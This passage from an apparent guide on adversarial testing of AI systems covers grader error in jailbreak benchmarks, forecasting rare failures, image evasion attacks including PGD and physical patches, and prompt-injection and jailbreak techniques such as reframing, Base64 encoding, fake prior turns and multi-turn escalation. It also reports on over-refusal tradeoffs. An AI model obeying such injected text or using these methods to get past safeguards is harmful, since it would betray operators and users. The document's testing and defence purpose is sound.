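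*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. Its team attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset, the four graders under test were right only slightly more often than chance, and combining their verdicts did not fix the problem. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but dropped to last place after correction for false alarms. Best-of-N generates many answers and keeps the one that a grader rates most harmful, so it also picks up harmless answers that the grader misjudged.

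Annotators labelled only answers that a separate grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the result excludes nearly all plain refusals. Graders would do better on the complete output of a test, where refusals are common and easy to recognise. But the insurer's testers would report the flagged answers as successes, so they should have a person check each one, or at least a large sample.

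### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

Researchers often report that one attack beats another, or that one model is safer than another, by comparing attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that such comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately.

Its main example is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack scored 31% with one answer per request, and the other scored 89% after a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 answers per request. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries with 98% probability, so the gap is weak evidence that the second attack is better.

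The same paper tested how often repeating a request is enough to get a harmful answer. It sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak and collected 50 answers to each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%. The graders differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but any new attack that gets many tries should have to beat plain repetition.

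The requests can also be a poor measure of harm. One of those 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a provider's rules can't reasonably be read to forbid. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to test, so a model that gave helpful answers to the other nine would have looked unsafe.

Finally, graders can make different errors on different models. In a constructed example, two systems both fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens because the grader misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. The insurer therefore learns little by comparing its assistant's 7% with a competitor's advertised figure. It can fairly compare its assistant before and after a fix if it keeps the letters, the number of tries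 and the success criteria the same, and checks the grader on both versions.

### Forecasting rare failures

An assistant that handles a million letters a year may fail in ways that a test with 1,000 letters never triggers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large-scale use. They estimate each request's probability of producing the harmful output, even when it is tiny, and look at how the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.

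The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose, for example, that the worst request in 100 succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000. Increasing the number of requests tenfold therefore multiplies −log p by 0.6. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will succeed about 1.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 8%.

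To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true worst case. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its extreme. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. A smaller test with freely written answers also gave useful forecasts.

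The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, but a fraudster who learns from each rejected claim will succeed more often than forecast. The experiments tested extrapolation only up to a factor of 1,000.

Estimating very small probabilities by brute force takes many runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of runs. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is 50 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-fiftieth of a success. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the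 model's internals, so the insurer's testers could not use it on the rented model.

Angell and colleagues also compared single and repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one that the grader marked as harmful. This figure is very sensitive to grader error, since a single false alarm is enough to count a request. Even a grader that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would count about 63% of requests that had received only harmless answers. The grader was StrongREJECT, and annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* often judged the answers it flagged to be harmless, so 74% may be much too high.

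### What tools automate and what people add

Tools make these numbers of runs practical. Five open-source ones cover much of the work:

| Tool | Target | What it automates |
|---|---|---|
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | Vision models and other predictive models | Evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference |
| Foolbox | Mainly image classifiers | Finding small perturbations that change the label |
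| garak | Language models | Sending stored families of hostile prompts and checking the replies |
| PyRIT | Language models and applications built on them | Rewriting prompts, holding conversations of several turns and scoring the replies |
| promptfoo | Applications built on language models | Generating hostile inputs for a particular application and rerunning them after changes |

*Investigation of vulnerabilities in large language models using an automated testing system*, by Khoma, Sabodashko and colleagues, describes how garak works. The tester chooses a model and one or more probes, which are sets of prompts for a particular attack. A generator connects garak to the model. Detectors then check the replies for signs that the attack succeeded, an evaluator calculates the success rates, and garak writes everything to a report file. Khoma and colleagues ran only five categories of probe,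 partly to save computing time. A claim that a model passed garak therefore means little without the list of probes and the number of runs.

None of these tools has information about the insurer's limit applying per accident, so a tester has to write that attack or describe the rule to the tool. Human testers can also study how a particular model behaves. In CAISI's experiment, the strongest standard attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time, so an automated test using only the standard attacks would have badly understated the danger.

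Larger groups of testers add variety. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that teams can automate much routine testing but still need people who know the setting, such as lawyers or specialists in the product's field. For the insurer, an experienced claims adjuster may think of frauds that a machine-learning expert would miss.

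AI models now do part of this creative work. Jones and colleagues used two Claude models to write attacks and asked which was the better use of a fixed budget. In one example, the cheaper model won because the budget covered ten times as many attempts, although the stronger model's results improved faster with each additional attempt. Their forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. In *ATTCK-R*, AI attackers held whole conversations with their targets, and successful attacks took four to five turns on average. The researchers had to discard 21 of 300 sampled conversations because of formatting errors. Neither study compared the AI attackers with skilled people.

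An AI attacker that learns from a grader's feedback may learn to fool the grader. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, several attacks refined their prompts repeatedly, but people did not consistently rate the later answers as more harmful than the earlier ones. Testers using such an attacker should count successes with a different grader from the one that guides it, and have a person read the answers that both graders accept.

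## Testing vision models with altered images and objects

Attacks on the insurer's damage grader are easier to judge than attacks on a chatbot, because the tester only has to check whether the grade rose. Finding an alteration that works is the hard part. Random specks in a photo rarely change the output of a good classifier, but a calculated change too faint for a person to notice often does.

### How small changes add up

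A linear classifier shows why. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a positive score means "severe damage", a negative score means "light damage", and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they add ε where a pixel's weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

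With 1,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the score rises by 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.3. A photo of light damage with a score of −0.2 ends up at +0.1, so the classifier labels it severe, although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the score typically shifts by only 0.03 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.01. The ratio of the calculated shift to the random one grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and is almost 400 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

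Modern classifiers are not linear, but most behave almost linearly when the input changes very little. The gradient then does the job of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

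### Choosing a limit

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and testers usually cap its size with a mathematical norm. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write the limit as a fraction such as 8/255, or about 0.03. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An ℓ0 limit caps how many pixels may change, but not by how much. In a patch attack, the attacker may make any change inside one small region, such as a sticker.

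Researchers chose limits like 8/255 so that a person would still see the same picture. OWASP instead derives the limit from the system under test. An altered input is feasible if it would get past the filters and people checking inputs, and if the attacker could produce it under real lighting, noise and timing. When images come straight from a low-resolution camera, for example, an attacker has little chance to make small, precise changes.

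This suggests that the insurer's test should use a looser limit on image changes than usual. If no person looks at the photos in claims below €1,000, an attacker could use a photo covered in coloured speckles as easily as one with subtle changes. But if the upload page shrinks and compresses every photo, it will erase some fine changes, so the testers need to submit their files through it.

### Projected gradient descent

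In general, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) while no entry of δ exceeds ε. In a targeted attack, they instead minimise the loss for the wrong label they want, such as "severe". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, describes a contest in which the attacker maximises the loss and the developer trains the model to keep that maximum low, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

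Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the sign method in small steps:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit, and keep every value between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
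5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check the label. If the attack failed, try another random start.

One step is xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where "clip" stands for step 4. For most of its experiments with the version without a random start, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used α = 0.15ε and 20 steps when the attack had access to the model's weights. At that step size, a pixel value reaches its limit after seven moves in the same direction, so 20 steps leave enough moves to reverse an early mistake.

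PGD can fail even when the model is vulnerable. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value before classification, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so step 3 has no direction to follow, but an altered photo that fools the model may still exist. A simple check is to raise ε to 0.5, which is enough to turn any photo uniform grey. If the model still appears to label nearly every photo correctly, the attack is broken.

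### Attacks without the weights

Square Attack needs only the scores a model returns. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image that change pixel values by the maximum allowed amount, +ε or −ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets the changes inside it to +ε or −ε at random, and queries the model. It keeps the new square if the correct label's lead over the runner-up shrinks, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

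OWASP's *Input threats* estimates that an evasion attack typically takes thousands of queries without knowledge of the model, and about a tenth as many with full knowledge. At one query per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries would last about a week, which gives the operator time to notice. A claimant who files a few claims and never sees the damage grade has no realistic way to run such an attack. That would change if the insurer added a web page that estimated repair costs instantly from a photo.

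An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target. They run PGD on a surrogate model they own, then submit the altered image to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. Fooling several surrogates at once makes success more likely. A long search can tailor the perturbation to the quirks of one surrogate, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used only 10 steps for transfer attacks. A claimant with some programming skill could collect photos of dented cars and train a damage grader at home, so this is probably the most realistic digital attack on the insurer.

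Some attacks need no optimisation. The attacker rotates, crops or rescales the photo, or uses knowledge of the task to find an image the model is likely to misread. OWASP suggests checking whether a classifier mistakes a red balloon on a sidewalk for a stop sign. The insurer's testers might photograph a scratch so closely that it fills the frame, or capture a reflection that resembles a dent. Ordinary blur, noise and bad weather also cause errors, but no attacker selects those errors for profit. If the insurer replaced its grader with a vision-language model, a claimant could also write instructions into the picture, which is a form of prompt injection.

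### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack within the limit. It can't exceed the accuracy on unaltered images, because an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack was designed to reduce that problem. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard attack for a public leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

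A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows how the attacks combine. A model trained to resist perturbations labels 46 of 50 small images correctly. Plain PGD at 8/255 reduces this to 29 of 50, or 58%. AutoAttack's first component leaves 27 correct, and its second causes one more error, so the robust accuracy is at most 26 of 50, or 52%.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar comparison for four larger models on 1,000 photos. Robust accuracy was 46.5% to 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack lowered it by a further 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. PGD alone therefore gives a decent first estimate for models like these, but it overestimates their robustness.

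RobustBench publishes results for several image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet contains ordinary photos in 1,000 categories. The highest-ranked and ordinary models in its published tables compare as follows:

| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
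| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Highest-ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest-ranked | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The ordinary models fail on every altered image. Even the top CIFAR-10 model mislabels about 21% of the images that it labels correctly when they are unaltered. The ranking has also changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the ranking's newest model dated from 2024.

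In the ImageNet rows, the robust model is more accurate on unaltered photos than the ordinary one, but it is also a much larger network. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the robust ones were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For the insurer, that would mean more honest claims graded wrongly, so a test report should always give accuracy on both altered and unaltered images.

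AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. It reported 18.50% robust accuracy for one model in the CIFAR-10 table, but an extra run of one AutoAttack component and 30 restarts of Square Attack cut that to 7.40%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators used images computed on the older model it was built from. A third has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but ranks second because a modified gradient attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it, and invites attacks designed for particular models.

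*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues, by contrast, that pixel changes of up to 8/255 are unrealistically strong. Simple detectors caught nearly all of AutoAttack's images at that limit, so few such attacks would succeed in practice. This matters only to operators who run a detector, and an attacker who knows about the detector can search for changes that also evade it.

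High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a model categorises images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust models confidently chose different labels, and asked 60 people to pick between those labels. Exactly one model in each pair had to match a person's choice, so the four models used to make the pictures could only average 50% agreement with people. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. An attacker who doesn't have to stay close to an existing photo may therefore find errors that a test at 4/255 would miss.

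### A complete evasion test

OWASP's procedure combines these methods into a pass/fail test. Testers check whether some inputs produce harmful outputs, whether the system can slow or stop an attacker's search for such inputs, and whether the attacker could prepare the attack on a surrogate model.

They begin by writing down the feasibility limits. Then they search in up to four ways, and may stop as soon as they find a feasible input with unacceptable consequences:

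| Search | What the testers use | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The target's weights, for example with PGD | The attacker could obtain the weights |
| Zero knowledge | Only the target's outputs, for example with Square Attack | The attacker can query the target repeatedly |
| Transfer | A surrogate that they find or train | A similar model, or suitable training data, is within the attacker's reach |
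| Heuristic | Rotation, scaling and knowledge of the task | Something about the task suggests an edit that might work |

Testers with full knowledge of the model try changes spread over the whole image and, where feasible, changes confined to one area. They start from samples of every class and from images that belong to none. The insurer's testers would include one photo of an undamaged car and one of a sofa. Testers stop searching once they have put in as much effort as the attacker in the threat model plausibly would.

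OWASP's worked example is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photo. The testers skip the perfect-knowledge search because an outsider is very unlikely to steal the weights. A zero-knowledge search finds some altered photos that change the estimate, but most are not feasible inputs, and the errors in the feasible ones are harmless. No ready-made model is available to use as a surrogate, but a database of horse photos with ages is, and the threat model includes a machine-learning expert with several days to spare. The testers therefore train their own surrogate and run PGD on it. Several of the resulting photos also fool the target, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

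If the testers had stopped after the zero-knowledge search, they would have passed this system. The result also depends heavily on the attacker's assumed skill, because testers whose threat model included only casual users would have ruled out training a surrogate.

OWASP recommends a separate feasibility test if testers are unsure whether an attacker could produce an input. For example, the testers might submit an altered photo through the normal upload page to see whether a filter blocks it, or print a pattern and photograph it. Since the insurer tolerates an occasional wrong grade, its testers also need to continue after the first success and estimate how often the attack works on new photos.

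### Detectors and segmentation models

An object detector proposes many candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It then keeps those that score above a threshold and removes near-duplicates. To hide an object, an attacker must push the score of every box around it below the threshold, because one remaining box is enough to detect it. The attack's loss function therefore combines the scores of these boxes or uses only the highest. To make a false object appear, the attacker needs only one box above the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes objects harder to hide and false ones easier to create, so testers should record the threshold and report the two success rates separately.

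A segmentation model assigns a label to every pixel, for instance to outline the road in a street scene. PGD still works if the tester adds up the loss over all pixels, but some of the optimization then goes into pixels that the model already mislabels. Testers commonly address this by giving more weight to the pixels that the model still labels correctly.

Attacks here can succeed to varying degrees, and the usual averages can hide their effect. Suppose a pedestrian fills 2% of an image and the attack makes the model label those pixels as road. If everything else stays correct, pixel accuracy is still 98%. A better measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. For this pedestrian, it drops to zero. If the insurer's model outlined dents and graded damage by their area, its testers would count an attack as successful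 when the outlined area grew enough to raise the grade.

### Attacks that survive a camera

A perturbation computed for one image file usually stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from a slightly different angle. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera adds its own noise. Expectation over transformation, which *PHANTOM* (2025) credits as the foundation of physical attacks, deals with this by searching for a pattern that works on average:

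maximise the mean of L(t(x + δ), y) over many viewing conditions t

At each step, the attacker draws random viewing conditions, such as angle, distance and brightness, and simulates how the pattern would look under each. The attacker then averages the gradients across these conditions and updates the pattern. Since a printed pattern doesn't have to be faint, the attacker usually limits its area or shape rather than how much each pixel changes.

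The pattern has to work under fewer conditions when the attacker controls the camera. A driver approaches a road sign from far away, so an attack on the sign has to work at many distances. The claimant takes the photo, so the pattern on the bumper has to work from only one position. *PHANTOM* describes an attack designed for a particular viewpoint, based on anamorphic art, which looks distorted except from the right angle.

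The insurer's testers can start with simulated photos, but they also need a real car, printed film and several phones. As a baseline, they should photograph the same car from the same positions without the pattern.

### Road signs and real cars

Road signs are the most studied target. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. A later, broader test found that attacks that work on one car rarely work on others.

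Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. On stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, they reproduced three published attacks that cover parts of a sign with printed patches so that detectors miss it. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Not every car could recognise both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. Each car recognised unaltered signs of the types it supported every time.

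The attack worked on all three drives in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the other 28. This 6.67% success rate compares with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. One of the three attacks had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here. Poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the failures, because the rebuilt attacks scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on the original surrogates, close to or above the published figures.

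Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure success. They usually average it over video frames, but Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have driven past it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove on, and these three cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for a detection, while a fake sign needs to work during only one such stretch.

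Suppose the approach has m such stretches and the attack works in each with probability x. If the stretches are independent, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is xᵐ, and the probability of making a fake sign appear at least once is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are about 3% and 97%, although the average over frames is 50% in both cases. Using a more detailed version of this formula, Wang and colleagues recalculated the three hiding attacks with full access to the target model:

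| Attack | Average over distances | Estimated success against a system that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For transfer attacks on six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The SIB paper also describes an attack that makes fake signs appear, for which the formula gives 87.6% with full access and 64.2% by transfer. Nobody drove the four cars past those fake signs, so the study has no road test of the attack that looks more dangerous from these figures.

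Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed stop signs had it. The formula may also exaggerate the effect, because an attack that works at 20 metres is more likely to work at 15, so results from neighbouring stretches of road are not independent. Hiding attacks might do better at normal speed, since the cars had about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away at 5 mph but would have under 4 seconds at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their setup represents at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts every such car from five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

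Other parts of a vehicle can also neutralise a successful attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused a component to miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the full system, which added tracking, planning and control. Fooling a component alone counts only as behavioural susceptibility, so testers should report when they attacked only the model rather than the complete product.

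Newer physical attacks report higher success rates, but on simpler targets than a commercial car:

- *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) projects infrared light onto a sign. People can't see it, but many camera sensors can. The experiments used two cameras of kinds common in driving systems, with a default distance of 4 metres. In an outdoor trial, 70% of attempts turned a yield sign into a priority-road sign. Someone aligned the projection by hand before the experiments, and a camera with a good infrared filter would probably not register it.
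- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) covers a vehicle in printed camouflage. The vehicle was a 1:18 scale model wrapped in matte film, photographed from various angles and distances and in different surroundings. The attack succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three groups of vision models. It had done better in a driving simulator, whose scenes did not exactly match the real ones.

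These two results show that a test limited to printed patches misses other feasible attacks, and that simulated success rates can be too high. They don't show what a driver on a public road would experience.

### Fooling face recognition

A face recognition system that unlocks an office door uses a spoof detector to check whether a live person is in front of the camera, and another component to compare the face with those of authorised staff. An intruder might try to fool the system by holding up a printed photo, playing a video on a tablet or wearing a silicone mask. Biometrics specialists call these presentation attacks.

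The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to measure the spoof detector's errors. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine, and testers calculate it separately for each type of spoof. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people that the detector rejects as spoofs. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a stricter threshold lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER.

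Averaging over all spoofs can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the testers get these results:

| Presentation | Number | Detector's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 200 | 2 accepted | APCER 1% |
| Video on a tablet | 200 | 6 accepted | APCER 3% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 20 accepted | APCER 40% |
| Genuine employee | 1,000 | 50 rejected | BPCER 5% |

The detector accepted 28 of 450 spoofs overall, or about 6%. But an intruder can choose to use a mask, so the relevant figure is the 40% acceptance rate for masks. Even if the detector had rejected all 50 masks, its true acceptance rate for masks could still be about 6%.

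The standard also has separate rates for cases where a system doesn't respond to a presentation at all, for example because it finds no face. For the complete door system, the standard defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks in which the system both accepts the spoof as live and matches it to the person the intruder is imitating.

A face-recognition system with low spoof-detection error rates can still be vulnerable to the optimised patterns described above. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues showed that printed spectacle frames could make a face-recognition model identify the wearer as someone else. A spoof detector that checks only for liveness would correctly accept the wearer, who is a live person, and the error would occur in the face comparison. Testers therefore need to attack the comparison too, using expectation over transformation to make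 the frames work as the wearer's head moves. They also need a separate test for an intruder who bypasses the camera and feeds fake video straight into the software, because ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks presented to the sensor.

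## Testing language models with hostile prompts

Fooling an image classifier usually takes calculation, but anyone can write an attack on a language model in ordinary sentences. A jailbreak makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. A direct prompt injection makes the model follow the user's instructions instead of the operator's. For example, a claimant's letter might get an insurer's assistant to pay €3,000 without an adjuster. This breaks the insurer's rules but is not a jailbreak, because the developer has no rule against approving payments.

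The difference matters mostly because different parties make the repair. The developer has to fix a jailbreak, by retraining the model or adding filters, while the insurer can prevent the payment by changing its own software. OWASP covers both attacks in a single prompt-injection test, so testers should record which rule each successful attack broke.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are both possible because the operator's rules and the claimant's letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where the system prompt ends, but the model has only learned from examples to give that part more weight, and no software enforces the priority. A claimant can therefore write a letter that imitates the operator, quotes an invented policy or includes a made-up exchange in which the assistant has already agreed. Refusal is also a learned tendency, and an unusual context can weaken it.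 Separate channels for instructions and data would probably help more against injection than against jailbreaks, since a jailbreaker's request is an instruction from the user.

### OWASP's procedure

The test has nine steps. Testers first collect known attacks from a public repository or a tool's built-in library. They check that the collection covers the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, confusing the model about its role and encoding the text.

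They then tailor the attacks to the system, because a stock collection of prompts contains many requests for dangerous recipes but none for a car repair. OWASP suggests basing the attacks on the data that could leak, the outputs that the business can't accept, and the actions that other software takes on the model's output. In one of its examples, an attacker persuades a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price. The insurer's testers would falsely state in a letter that an adjuster has already approved the claim, or split one repair across several claims.

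In the third step, the testers pair each attack with a rule for detecting success, so that most of the test can run automatically:

| Aim of the attack | Detection rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| A payment above the limit | The dummy ledger shows more than €1,000 for one accident without an adjuster | A written promise to pay |
| Another customer's data | The reply contains the telephone number of an invented customer | A reply that gives the address instead |
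| The system prompt | The reply contains a random string that the testers hid in the prompt | A paraphrase of the rules |
| An insulting letter | A person or a grader model reads the reply | Whatever the grader misjudges |

In OWASP's example, a tester asks the model for someone's telephone number and checks the reply for any series of digits. An insurer using this rule would flag every reply containing a claim number.

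In the fourth step, if the system also feeds outside documents to the model, the testers put the attacks into those documents as well. In the fifth, they replace words with synonyms, change the formatting or encode the text, since an attack may have failed only because a filter or the model recognised its wording. OWASP describes this step as a test of whether attacks can evade the detection mechanisms. The testers then run all the attacks several times through the production interface.

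Testers next judge how much harm each successful attack could do. They ask how easily the user could have found dangerous information elsewhere, or whether a false promise would legally bind the company. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks, so the likelihood of an attack is high wherever an outsider can type directly into the system. It also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it was rare in the test.

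The last step is to rerun the test regularly, and at least before deployment, with an updated collection of prompts. Old collections become less effective because providers block widely shared prompts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore kept the mechanism behind public jailbreaks but reworded the prompts. A tool that sends only well-known prompts verbatim may test little more than the provider's blocklist.

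### Checking that honest requests still work

An assistant could resist every attack on the payment limit by rejecting every claim, including honest ones. OWASP therefore adds positive testing, in which testers send benign inputs through the same system and count how many it wrongly blocks. The most useful benign inputs look a little like attacks. The insurer's testers might include an honest letter that quotes the payment rules, one that describes an exploding gas bottle, and one from a customer who has changed banks.

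Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows why testers need to measure both how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Anthropic sent the model both kinds of request on sensitive subjects in seven languages, without the extra safeguards used in production. With no system prompt, 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the benign requests. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the harmless share rose to 99.53%, but the model refused 0.34% of the benign requests.

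If 1 in 100 sensitive requests is harmful, then in 10,000 such requests the system prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. The prompt is worth using if the harmful answers concern weapons, but probably not if they contain only crude humor.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, using four public evaluations and Artificial Analysis' own adversarial test. Such an index penalises a model that refuses everything. A test report should still list the two error rates separately, because a client can't tell from a combined score which one needs improvement.

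### Reframing, encoding and long conversations

Timm and colleagues, who work with the non-profit FAR.AI, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example in a story, a role-play or an unfinished technical document for the model to complete. Another 21 strengthen the attack with additions such as a persona, a false claim of authority or invented earlier turns in which the model complied. Seventeen change the form of the text, and the remaining six are follow-up messages that ask for more detail or use the model's own answer against it. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

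Reframing works because a language model continues text in whatever way the context makes likely. A half-finished chapter of a novel looks much less like the examples on which the developer trained refusals than a direct request for a poison recipe does. Encoding exploits a similar gap, since a model may have learned to read Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, without seeing many refusals of requests written in it. Timm and colleagues applied at most one transformation per attack because chaining them tends to produce text that the model can't read.

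In a long conversation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps. Each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the next request looks like a minor extension of what the model has already provided. OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a request on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

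The network-equipment company Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 models. Single messages succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations between 7.89% and 88.30%. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. A conversation gives the attacker more tries, so part of the increase may reflect persistence rather than a special weakness to conversations. However, three versions of Amazon's Nova model resisted conversations better than single messages, which extra tries can't explain. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, coincided with a drop of almost 45 percentage points in the success rate of conversation attacks.

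### Searching for a suffix with gradients

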